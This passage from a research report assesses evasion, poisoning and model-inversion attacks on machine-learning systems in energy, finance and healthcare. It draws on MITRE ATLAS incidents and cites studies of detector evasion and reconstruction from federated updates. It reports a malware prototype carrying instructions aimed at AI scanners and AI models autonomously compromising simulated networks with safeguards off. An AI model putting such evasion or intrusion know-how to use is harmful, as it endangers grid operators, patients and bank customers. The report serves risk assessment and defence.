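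A demand forecast for a single home can reveal when the home is usually empty, without any model inversion. If the forecast shows almost no demand between nine and five on weekdays, anyone who sees it can infer that the residents are usually out then. A forecast for a whole district would not reveal this about individual homes.

There is little direct evidence on what attackers can recover from federated forecasting models. The Australian study of 20 homes tested poisoning, not reconstruction, and most work on gradient inversion uses images. The findings of Diana and colleagues are the most relevant, because a demand forecast also predicts a number from a row of numbers. Their attack also recovered every record in a dataset of house sales, whose records are more alike than the census records. But many forecasting models have more complicated structures than the networks they tested, so exact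 recovery of household readings is a plausible but untested risk.

The harm could be greater with household data than in the census experiment, for two reasons. First, when each home sends its own update, whoever runs the server knows which home the data came from and doesn't have to match records to people. Second, forecasting models often train on overlapping stretches of time. If each training example contains the previous 24 hours of half-hourly readings, a year produces about 17,500 examples, but an attacker could get the whole year of readings by recovering the right 365, about 2% of them. The attacker could also use overlaps between examples to check whether a reconstruction was correct.

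The overlap also weakens differential privacy if the developer protects each training example separately. With ε = 1, adding or removing one example can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e. For a reading that appears in 48 examples, that limit rises to e to the power 48, which is practically no protection. The developer has to treat the entire household as one record. The noise needed to hide one home might barely affect the forecasts in a scheme with 100,000 homes, but could easily make them useless in a scheme with 20.

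## Have these attacks been seen outside the laboratory?

Criminals have fooled machine-learning models in the real world, mostly to get past identity checks. But there is very little public evidence of attacks on the models that forecast electricity demand, trade shares or read scans. Many of the events that people cite as examples were cases where hackers broke into ordinary computer systems without attacking any models, or where false information moved a market and trading programs may or may not have processed it.

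### The incidents in MITRE's database

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The July 2026 release has 68 case studies. In 50 of them, researchers were testing a system or demonstrating a weakness. The other 18 are incidents, and they cover much more than evasion, poisoning and inversion.

| What happened | Incidents | Example |
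|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 5 | Fraudsters got past a tax office's face check |
| Data poisoning | 2 | Users taught a chatbot to repeat abuse |
| Model inversion | 0 | None |
| Copying a model through its answers | 1 | Three Chinese laboratories trained models on Claude's outputs |
| Tampered software or exposed systems | 6 | Somebody hid malware in downloadable models |
| Stolen or misused AI services | 4 | Criminals used stolen passwords to resell access to language models |

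Only seven of the 18 incidents are evasion or poisoning attacks, and none of the 68 case studies describes an attack on a grid, trading or hospital model.

The most expensive evasion case began in 2018, when two people in China hijacked a camera feed to get past a tax office's face-recognition check. They sent invoices from a shell company through the tax system and collected $77 million.

A man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California in 2020 and 2021 and received at least $3.4 million. He forged driving licences with photos of himself in wigs, then wore the matching wig in the selfie that the identity-checking company ID.me compared with each licence. The face comparison was arguably correct, because both pictures showed the same man, but the system failed to detect that the licences were forged.

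The third case shows that an attack can fool a model without fooling the system it belongs to. Phishing sites imitate a company's login page to steal passwords, and in 2022 researchers at Norton found altered brand logos in the logs of a commercial phishing detector. The logos fooled the model that recognises brands, which would have counted as a success in an experiment on that model alone, but other parts of the detector still flagged the sites.

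The other two evasion cases involve no confirmed loss. In one, criminals sold a deepfake tool for opening accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges. In the other, a malware prototype contained instructions meant to fool AI-based scanners, but the instructions didn't work on the models that researchers tried.

Both poisoning cases are old. In 2016, users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to repeat abuse, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours. In 2020, somebody flooded a virus-sharing site with altered copies of one ransomware program. Some of the copies could no longer run but were still classified as that ransomware. It is unclear whether this did any damage.

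MITRE also grades each technique by the evidence for it. It rates evasion and data poisoning as "Realized", meaning attackers have used them in real incidents. It rates model inversion and membership inference as only "Feasible", meaning the evidence comes from research.

### Fake orders and false headlines

In finance, spoofing most closely resembles the laboratory attacks on trading models. In 2011, the American trader Michael Coscia used programs that placed large futures orders and cancelled them almost immediately, while he profited from the price movements through smaller orders. The programmer testified that the large orders were meant as decoys. Coscia made about $1.4 million in ten weeks and in 2015 became the first person convicted of spoofing in a US criminal trial. In 2020, the bank JPMorgan paid $920 million to settle charges that its traders had spoofed the markets for precious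 metals and US government debt.

These cases show that traders can profit by deceiving others with fake orders, but not that anyone fooled a machine-learning model. Prosecutors had to prove that the trader intended to cancel the orders. They didn't have to establish whether the victims were people, programs with fixed rules or trained models.

The harm to the wider market is also disputed. Navinder Sarao, a British trader, pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing that included orders placed on 6 May 2010, the day of the "flash crash". US shares fell by about 9% that day and recovered most of the loss within minutes. In their original report, regulators mainly blamed one large automated sale by an investment fund, and economists still disagree about how much Sarao contributed.

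False news has moved prices too. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and reported explosions at the White House. The Dow Jones index fell by about 1% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly once the news agency denied the report. It is still unclear how much of the fall came from trading programs that scan the news, which many commentators blamed, how much from people reading Twitter, and how much from other programs that sell automatically when prices fall.

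On 7 April 2025, a false headline claimed that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs for every country except China. It spread on X, and then the television channel CNBC and the news agency Reuters repeated it. US shares gained more than $2 trillion within about ten minutes and lost most of it after the White House denied the report. The headline seems to have come from a misreading of a television interview, so it may not have been an attack. It also reached human traders through television, which makes the role of algorithms even harder to isolate than in 2013.

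Both headlines show how far one false report can move a market, so they are good evidence about severity but weak evidence that anyone can do this by fooling a model. The experiments on news-reading agents make such an attack plausible, but these agents are still new.

### Blackouts that involved no machine learning

The best-known cyberattacks on power grids were conventional intrusions that did not target machine-learning models. In December 2015, hackers who had spent months inside the networks of three Ukrainian electricity companies took control of the operators' software and opened circuit breakers. About 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours. A year later, malware that could send commands directly to substation equipment cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour.

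Later attacks also appear to have been conventional intrusions. CERT Polska's *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes intrusions at a heat-and-power plant and at more than 30 points where renewable energy sites connect to the Polish grid. Each compromised wind-farm substation had a device that served as both firewall and remote-access gateway.

An essay in Small Wars Journal (2026) uses another Ukrainian outage, from October 2022, as a template for future attacks on military AI. In its account, the Russian group Sandworm studied the substations' control systems for months and then used the grid's own management software to trip the breakers. An attacker could study a model in the same way. But the software in Ukraine only carried out commands and made no predictions, so the outage isn't evidence that anyone has attacked a model.

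The grid attacks in the research literature that falsify meter readings require long access to a utility's network. The hackers in the Ukrainian cases had that access, so the assumption is realistic. Once inside, however, they opened the breakers directly. An attacker who wanted to cause losses for months without anyone noticing would have more reason to manipulate a model.

### Healthcare

No case study in ATLAS involves a clinical model, although other databases may contain cases that ATLAS lacks. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no sophisticated attack in 2019, and the 2026 review of medical poisoning by Abtahi and colleagues documents no real attack either. The closest thing to manipulation in everyday practice is choosing billing codes to get a claim past an insurer, which requires no knowledge of machine learning.

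In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) describe testing one route of attack in a working hospital. With the hospital's permission, they planted a small device on the network connection of its CT scanner and used it to intercept scans. They had also built a program that could add tumours to such scans or remove them. The test showed that the necessary access was possible in one hospital, but not that criminals have used it.

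Conventional attacks have already done great harm. In 2024, a ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims, exposed the data of about 190 million people and disrupted payments across the United States. The hackers got in through a remote-access system that required only a password. Criminals who can steal records on this scale have little reason to reconstruct a few of them from a model.

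### Do researchers exaggerate the threat?

Some specialists think much of the research describes attacks few criminals would bother with. In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that real attackers use simple tactics, and that security teams therefore give sophisticated attacks on models a low priority. The phishing logos were one of their examples, because the attackers seem to have edited them by hand. They want researchers' threat models, which set out what an attacker is assumed to know and be able to do, to include the money and time an attack would take. A fraudster who can cheaply buy more stolen card numbers, for instance, has little reason to spend weeks training a substitute for a bank's model.

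*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) compared the assumptions behind the six most studied attacks with survey answers from 271 people who work with AI in industry. It found that all six attacks could apply in practice, but that researchers often assume attackers have information that is seldom available in real systems.

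*Adversarial Machine Learning in Industrial IoT* (Alsaidlani, Rashid and Aljabri, August 2026) supports this criticism. The review covers industrial systems, including power grids, and classifies 28 attack studies by what the attacker knew.

| Attacker's knowledge | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| White-box only | 14 | 50% |
| Gray-box only | 5 | 18% |
| Black-box only | 6 | 21% |
| More than one setting | 3 | 11% |

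Only one of the 28 studies compared white-box and black-box attacks on the same model. The most severe results tended to come from white-box tests, such as one in which a model's accuracy fell from 98.7% to 0.03%. Alsaidlani and colleagues treat such figures as upper limits on a system's vulnerability, not as predictions of what would happen in a factory or a control room. They consider it more realistic to assume that someone attacking a grid understands how its sensors and equipment relate to one another but can't see inside the model.

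An attack can still succeed under more realistic conditions. In one black-box study in the review, a program learned to falsify sensor readings by observing only whether a detector raised an alarm. It cut the detection rate from 100% to 0%, but it needed about 600 rounds of practice, and a real operator would probably investigate long before the last one.

Another study used a water tank with real industrial controllers, and its black-box attacks had to follow the rules of the control protocol. Their success in evading the detector depended heavily on what the attacker was trying to do. Attacks that only gathered information succeeded every time. The success rate was 81% for attacks that misused the protocol's function codes, which tell a controller what to do, and 21% for injection attacks.

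The critics make a good case that laboratory success rates overstate the likelihood of an attack. Their argument has much less bearing on severity.

### What a lack of reports can prove

Some attacks may go unreported because they leave so little trace. A bank eventually notices missing money, but a poisoned model just looks slightly worse than it should. Inversion is even harder to detect because the attacker's queries can look like ordinary use, and an attacker with a copy of the model doesn't need to query the owner's system at all.

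How much the lack of reports proves depends on how often an attack would become public. If there have been N attacks and each has an independent chance p of becoming public, then

P(no public reports) = (1 − p)^N.

Successful poisoning and inversion attacks are surely less likely to become public than evasion attacks that cause a visible loss, so a lack of reports is weaker evidence that they are rare. Nobody knows the real chances, but invented percentages can illustrate the difference. If half of all successful evasion attacks on some kind of model became public, five attacks would all go unreported only about 3% of the time, so a lack of reports would suggest that there had been very few. If only 5% of successful poisoning attacks became public, 20 attacks would all go unreported about 36% of the time, and it would take around 60 attacks to bring that chance down to 5%.

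Few organisations seem well placed to find such attacks. Alsaidlani and colleagues cite interviews with practitioners, who often lacked suitable tools and knew little about threats to machine learning. Markovic (2026), in *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list*, reports on a PwC survey of 3,934 business and technology leaders. Half of the security and technology executives put attacks on AI systems among their five biggest gaps in preparedness, more than chose any other threat. Of seven measures for managing data risks, the average company had introduced only three across the whole organisation. The survey measures how worried and prepared companies are, not how often they are attacked.

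This reply would work equally well for any attack that is hard to detect, so it is a good reason to look harder but not evidence that hidden attacks exist. Some organisations are starting to look. The Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) announced a US facility for evaluating AI models used in grid operations and planning. Testing can find weaknesses before an attacker does, but finding past attacks would also require utilities to keep old training data and logs.

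### How attacks made with AI could help attacks on AI

An attack on AI makes a model fail or leak information. In an attack made with AI, the attacker uses a model, and the victim may not use AI at all. The ATLAS database has a malware case of each kind from 2025. The prototype with hidden instructions for AI-based scanners was an attempted attack on AI. LAMEHUG, which Ukrainian authorities linked to Russian state hackers, was made with AI, because it used a language model to write commands for the computers it had infected. People often confuse the two kinds. The PwC survey, for example, listed adversarial attacks and data poisoning as "AI-enabled attacks" alongside AI-directed botnets.

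The two are connected, however, because an AI system that can break into a network can also give an attacker access to the data and models inside it. On 1 December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported a large advance in this ability. Without human help, both OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network, which had no deliberately planted way in, in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

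The test was easier than a real attack because OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The AI Security Institute also says that its simulated networks start with the attacker already having some access, and that they don't penalise a model for setting off alerts. The result is therefore much better evidence about moving through a network than about getting into one unnoticed.

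Tests on real products suggest a smaller but still rapid advance. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, describes challenges that used real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 17%. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category, so well-protected systems still seem hard for them to hack.

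Safeguards may not restrict these abilities for long. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports the institute's estimate that models anyone can download are four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability. Users can easily bypass the safeguards on downloaded models. If the gap holds, criminals could have a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra by about mid-2027. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is already telling organisations to reassess their resilience.

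This matters for any estimate of likelihood that treats access as rare. Suppose an attack on a grid's state estimation has a 5% chance of getting into the network, then a 50% chance of learning enough about the grid and a 50% chance of going unnoticed. The overall chance is

0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25%.

If AI tools raise the chance of getting in to 20%, the overall chance rises to 5%, even though the attack on the model itself is no better. An intruder who copies the model can also use a white-box attack instead of a black-box one, which makes white-box experiments more relevant.

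Easier access would most help attackers who want to poison a hospital's archive, falsify a utility's meter readings or steal a bank's model, because most outsiders lack the access these attacks require. It would make little difference to a fraudster testing card payments or someone publishing false news about a share, who already has the access they need. Easier access would also help with ransomware, theft and sabotage, which intruders have so far preferred to attacks on models, so break-ins could rise sharply while attacks on models remain a small share of them.

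## Which attack does the most harm in each sector?

Evasion could do the most damage in energy and finance. In healthcare, poisoning and evasion could both kill patients, but poisoning could affect more of them. This ranking compares the worst credible harm from each attack and is based on this report's own ratings, not published findings.

### The rating rule

| Severity | Kind of harm |
|---|---|
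| 1 | Local and reversible, such as a short power cut in a few streets |
| 2 | Lasting but limited, such as a loss that one organisation can absorb, or exposure of private facts that go out of date |
| 3 | Lasting and heavy, such as large losses spread over many people, a serious injury, or exposure that could cost someone a job |
| 4 | Deaths, or widespread loss of an essential service |

A harm counts as credible if experiments, incidents or well-documented accidents support each step from the attack to the harm, even if no single study covers every step.

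A separate column rates the likelihood of any successful attack of that kind, not of the worst outcome. The likelihood is high if criminals already attack similar models this way, medium if many people have both the access and a motive, and low if the access is rare or the motive is weak.

Combining harm and the attacker's effort in one score can mislead. Chao and colleagues, for example, score each microgrid by dividing the share of demand left unrestored by the number of weather entries the attacker had to alter. Four alterations left 81% of demand unrestored in microgrid 4, for a score of 0.20, while six left 22% unrestored in microgrid 2, for a score of 0.04. Microgrid 4's score is more than five times as high, although the harm was less than four times as great.

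Evidence comes in four grades. An incident is a real attack. A realistic test uses a working system or private records, under limits a real attacker would face. A benchmark uses public data, a simulation or a model outside its normal setting. An argument is an inference from other evidence.

### The nine combinations

| Attack and sector | Worst credible harm | Severity | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
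| Evasion, energy | False readings hide an overload and a region loses power | 4 | Low | Benchmark for the false readings, argument for the blackout |
| Poisoning, energy | Customers pay for months of wasted generation | 3 | Low | Benchmark |
| Inversion, energy | A stranger learns when homes are empty | 2 | Low | Argument |
| Evasion, finance | Many trading agents act on one false report and their owners lose heavily | 3 | High | Incident for fraud, argument for losses across a market |
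| Poisoning, finance | A bank's model misses more fraud after each retraining | 2 | Medium | Realistic test |
| Inversion, finance | Whoever runs a shared model reads customers' financial records | 2 | Low | Benchmark |
| Evasion, healthcare | A model misses a disease or gives dangerous advice and a patient dies | 4 | Medium | Benchmark for the wrong answer, argument for the death |
| Poisoning, healthcare | A shared model misses a disease in one group of patients and some of them die | 4 | Low | Benchmark for the wrong answer, argument for the deaths |
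| Inversion, healthcare | Somebody links a diagnosis to a named patient | 3 | Low | Benchmark for the leak, argument for naming the patient |

The next table shows how far each harm could spread, how long it could last, and what the attacker and defender need.

| Attack and sector | Reach | Duration and reversibility | Access needed | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion, energy | A region | Hours or days, but deaths are permanent | Meter readings or weather data | Independent measurements and spare capacity |
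| Poisoning, energy | A utility's customers | Until retraining, and the money is gone | Training data or a place in a joint forecast | Physical limits and checks against a conventional solver |
| Inversion, energy | Homes in a joint forecast | Permanent, but routines change | Control of the server | Differential privacy for whole households |
| Evasion, finance | Owners of similar agents, or one bank | Prices may recover in minutes, but losses remain | A public post, payment or application | Limits on what one unconfirmed input can trigger |
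| Poisoning, finance | One bank and its customers | Months, with little money recovered | Payments that the model misses | Corrected labels before retraining |
| Inversion, finance | Customers of the participating banks | Permanent, but incomes and debts change | Control of the server | Checks on the parameters the server sends |
| Evasion, healthcare | Usually one patient per altered input | One wrong answer, but injury may be permanent | An image, record or message | A clinician who reads the original |
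| Poisoning, healthcare | Every hospital that uses the model | Until someone replaces the model, but injury may be permanent | Training records or a shared model | Separate tests for each group of patients |
| Inversion, healthcare | Patients in the training data, and some outside it | Permanent | Answers, parameters or updates | Limits on access and on the detail of answers |

### Reasons for the ratings

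In energy, evasion gets a 4 because it can hide an overload from the operators who need to relieve it. In August 2003, a blackout that began in Ohio cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. A software fault had disabled one utility's alarms, and bad data had disabled a regional operator's state estimator for much of the afternoon. Neither failure was caused by an attack, but the blackout shows what can happen when operators don't know the state of the grid. An attacker could mislead them deliberately with false data injection, although the simulations described earlier did not come close to producing a regional blackout.

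A poisoned forecast is less dangerous because rising demand reveals the error, usually hours before the peak, so the operator has time to find more power. Wasted money is the more credible harm. If the cheapest safe generation costs a utility €1 billion a year, the attack by Agah and colleagues on their most robust design would add about €70 million. That estimate is on the high side because their attacker could change demand figures by up to 75%. Inversion gets a 2 because a household's routine is private but soon out of date, and no one has yet tested whether an attacker can recover exact household readings.

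In finance, evasion has become easier to attempt. The trading attack that Nehemya and colleagues described in 2020 required control of the price feed. The attacker in Wang and Saxena's 2026 study needed only a public post. Wang and Saxena also reviewed 15 academic trading systems and found none that both verified the source of a news item and checked it against other outlets. The rating is 3 rather than 4 because past price swings from false headlines reversed quickly and exchanges can pause trading.

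Poisoning a bank's fraud model gets a 2 because a large bank can absorb the losses seen in experiments. Zeng and colleagues rank inserting a few malicious records into financial data as a greater systemic risk than changing labels or altering existing values, because it takes very little data and can shift a model gradually. However, the experiments they cite on inserting records used images, artificial data and a recommender for cloud services, so the ranking assumes the results carry over to finance.

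Inversion also gets a 2 in finance. The most successful attack recovered complete income records, but the records had no names, and the attacker had to control the server.

In healthcare, poisoning can harm more patients than evasion. A poisoned model can miss a disease in every hospital that uses it, while an altered scan affects only one patient, though it can be fatal. Evasion is more likely, because the people who handle scans and billing codes could profit from changing them. Many hospital staff could also add false training records, but few would gain from missed diagnoses.

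Success rates for poisoning don't show how likely it is either. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) argues that averages over random targets mix easy cases with hard ones. Attacks were much less effective on cases that a clean model had classified correctly throughout its training. An attacker who wants a model to misdiagnose a particular patient may therefore be less likely to succeed than the average suggests, while a fraudster who can use whichever payment works may be more likely to.

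Inversion gets a 3 in healthcare because in the worst case it reveals a diagnosis, which can stay sensitive for life. The information recovered in the experiments was much less sensitive. In the warfarin attack, for instance, the attacker guessed a gene that reveals little about a person's health.

### How long the harm lasts

Poisoning lasts until somebody retrains the model, but an attacker can repeat an evasion attack, so poisoning doesn't always cost more. Suppose a fraudster gets five €500 payments a day past the invented bank's model for 30 days. The bank loses

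5 × 30 × €500 = €75,000,

which is more than the €60,000 it would lose in a year if poisoning made the model miss an extra 1% of frauds. Poisoning costs more if the damage grows with each retraining, or if nobody notices it for years.

The harm can also outlast either attack. Retraining a model stops its errors, but it doesn't help a patient whose cancer has spread since the model missed it.

Model inversion can't be undone, because an attacker who has extracted a diagnosis still knows it after the model is deleted. It seldom causes physical harm because the model keeps giving correct answers, so doctors and grid operators don't act on wrong ones. For physical harm to occur, someone has to use the stolen information against its owner.

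Industrial data could be an exception. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partners in six other countries, warns that gathering a plant's operating data in one place creates a new risk, because attackers who obtain the data can plan more precise damage to equipment. An attacker who reconstructed the same data from a model would presumably gain the same advantage.

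### Speed, human review and spare capacity

The same attack can deserve a 1 in one organisation and a 4 in another. A forecasting error matters little if the operator has enough spare generation. In the earlier example, a forecast 10% too low left an operator with a 5% reserve 55 megawatts short of a 1,000-megawatt peak. With a 12% reserve, the operator would have committed

900 × 1.12 = 1,008 megawatts,

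enough to meet demand without cutting anyone off. Spare capacity probably also explains why one of the four microgrids that Chao and colleagues tested recovered fully despite the attack.

Speed matters because people need time to notice a mistake. CISA advises caution with AI that directly controls equipment, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It recommends limiting such control unless a person is involved, and keeping a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation. Wang and Saxena make a similar point about trading. A supervised trading desk had about three minutes to question the false White House report in 2013, while an AI agent trades without human approval.

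It is hard to establish how often AI controls grid equipment. In *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, Crichton, Ji and colleagues (2024) reviewed reported uses of AI in energy, finance and water. They found no explicit example of generative AI in systems that monitor or control physical equipment, and fairly limited use of older AI methods there. The review dates from October 2024, so adoption may have grown since. If more models control equipment directly, a severe outcome will become more likely even if the attacks don't improve.

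Human review works best when the reviewer has information that the attacker hasn't altered. If a radiologist reads every scan, for instance, the worst harm from a manipulated model might be a short delay instead of a death. CISA warns that operators who rely too much on AI may lose the skills they need to work without it, so review may become less effective as organisations come to depend on it.

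### Two published mappings

*Securing AI Systems*, a June 2025 guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, links eleven types of attack to eleven impacts and sorts the impacts by whether they damage confidentiality, integrity or availability.

| Attack | Impacts in the Japanese guide |
|---|---|
| Evasion | Wrong outputs, misleading explanations |
| Data poisoning | Wrong outputs, leaks of training data |
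| Model inversion | Leaks of training data |

The guide includes two effects that the nine ratings leave out. An evasion attack can change the highlighted areas meant to explain a model's answer, which could mislead a doctor who uses them to check the answer. Poisoning can also make a model leak more of its training data, so one attack can cause both kinds of harm. The guide's detailed table lists poisoning as a cause of leaks, but its quick-reference table omits it.

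The guide doesn't rate severity or likelihood, or compare sectors. It classifies both a missed cancer and a mislabelled holiday photo as "model malfunction". It covers only impacts on the computer system, so a wrong dispatch counts as a loss of integrity even if it leaves a city without power. It also excludes federated learning, which accounts for much of the evidence on poisoning and inversion in these sectors. Finally, it assumes that an organisation blocks unauthorised access to its network, but many of the attacks on power grids begin with such access.

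In the 2025 conference paper *Strengthening AI Critical Infrastructure Security with the MIT AI Risk Repository*, Carroll searches two databases, MITRE ATLAS and the MIT AI Risk Repository, for threats to infrastructure. The repository collects risks from published frameworks. Carroll wants to show that engineers without security training can use the databases, and tests this by searching for "poisoning".

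The MIT repository returned three entries out of 1,520. The search tool for ATLAS returned five techniques, but only one involved training data. Two of the others redirect traffic on a local network, one intercepts it, and one manipulates search-engine results. Carroll also names hacking groups such as APT28 and Lazarus, but the link comes from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional attacks, so it isn't evidence that these groups have poisoned a model. Keyword searches like these can easily mislead the engineers who use them.

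Carroll chose poisoning partly because an attacker could reportedly corrupt 0.01% of a dataset for $60. That figure comes from research on huge public datasets collected from the web, so it is a poor guide to the cost of corrupting a hospital's archive or a bank's payment records. The paper lists uses of AI in all 16 US infrastructure sectors, but it doesn't apply the search to any of them, rate severity, or work through evasion or inversion.

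Neither mapping therefore confirms or contradicts the nine ratings. The Japanese guide is more useful for working out what an attack could do to a model, but an organisation still has to assess how people would be affected if the model failed.

### What happens if the rule changes

The ratings so far are based on the worst credible harm. The table below compares them with ratings under three other rules. "Measured harm" counts only the largest harm measured in an incident or experiment, including simulated harm. "Worst-hit person" is based on how badly the worst-hit person suffers, regardless of how many others do. "People affected" is based only on the number of people harmed, with a 1 for fewer than 100, a 2 for up to 10,000, a 3 for up to a million and a 4 for more.

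| Attack and sector | Worst credible harm | Measured harm | Worst-hit person | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion, energy | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Poisoning, energy | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Inversion, energy | 2 | None | 2 | 2 |
| Evasion, finance | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Poisoning, finance | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Inversion, finance | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Evasion, healthcare | 4 | None | 4 | 1 |
| Poisoning, healthcare | 4 | None | 4 | 2 |
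| Inversion, healthcare | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Counting only measured harm changes the ranking most. All three scores of 4 disappear, because the clinical experiments measured wrong answers rather than injuries, and the clearest outage in the grid experiments was a simulated one in a small local network. Harm in finance is easier to measure because researchers and courts can count stolen money. The largest loss was the $77 million that fraudsters obtained by fooling a Chinese tax office's face check, which scores 2 because a government can absorb the loss.

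Under this rule, poisoning moves ahead of evasion in energy, and inversion comes first in healthcare. Inversion ranks first because researchers have measured leaks directly but haven't followed the effects of manipulated diagnoses on patients, so the ranking doesn't show that leaking genetic data is worse than missing a cancer.

Poisoning a fraud model rates as more severe if we count only the harm to the worst-hit person. In the simulation based on real bank records, the most successful attacker stole up to €1 million from 30 customers, or about €33,000 each. A bank could absorb that loss, but a customer who didn't get a refund might not recover. Credit models can harm individuals without any theft. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) notes that they can restrict people's financial opportunities and may create systemic risk when lenders use them widely.

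Counting people lowers evasion in healthcare from 4 to 1, because an attacker usually has to alter each patient's data separately. Poisoning there drops only to 2. In the earlier example, a backdoor caused four or five extra missed lung cancers a year at one hospital. If the same model ran in 50 to 200 hospitals, the range that Abtahi and colleagues project for a single compromised supplier, it would cause roughly 225 to 900 a year. Poisoning in energy rises to 4, because a large utility can pass the cost of wasted power on to millions of customers.

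Evasion ranks first or joint first in finance under all four rules, and in energy under every rule except measured harm. Poisoning ranks first or joint first in healthcare, also under every rule except measured harm. These rankings are more reliable than the individual numbers.

### Can injury, money and privacy share a scale?

The four levels only rank harms by severity, so two harms rated 2 don't add up to one rated 4. The scale can therefore cover both leaked records and deaths without implying that some number of leaked records equals a death.

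But organisations have to compare these harms, because a hospital has one security budget for protecting both its patients and their records. Governments already compare money with lives, as the US Department of Transportation does when it values preventing a death at more than $13 million to decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. On that basis, €70 million of wasted electricity would be about as bad as five or six deaths, and worse than one missed cancer. Many people would reject that conclusion, and there is no agreed price for privacy.

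Many comparisons within a sector don't need a common scale for different kinds of harm, because evasion and poisoning both cost banks money and both can injure patients. The main difficulty is comparing either of them with inversion, which exposes private data, so it is worth checking how much the ranking depends on the value given to privacy.

If every inversion rating rose by one level, inversion would tie with evasion in finance and with both other attacks in healthcare, but evasion would still lead in energy. If the ratings rose by two levels, up to the maximum of 4, inversion would lead in finance and tie for first in the other two sectors. Someone who considers exposing a customer's finances as bad as a death would therefore rank inversion first in finance, while someone who considers it only somewhat worse than the ratings suggest would rank it level with evasion.
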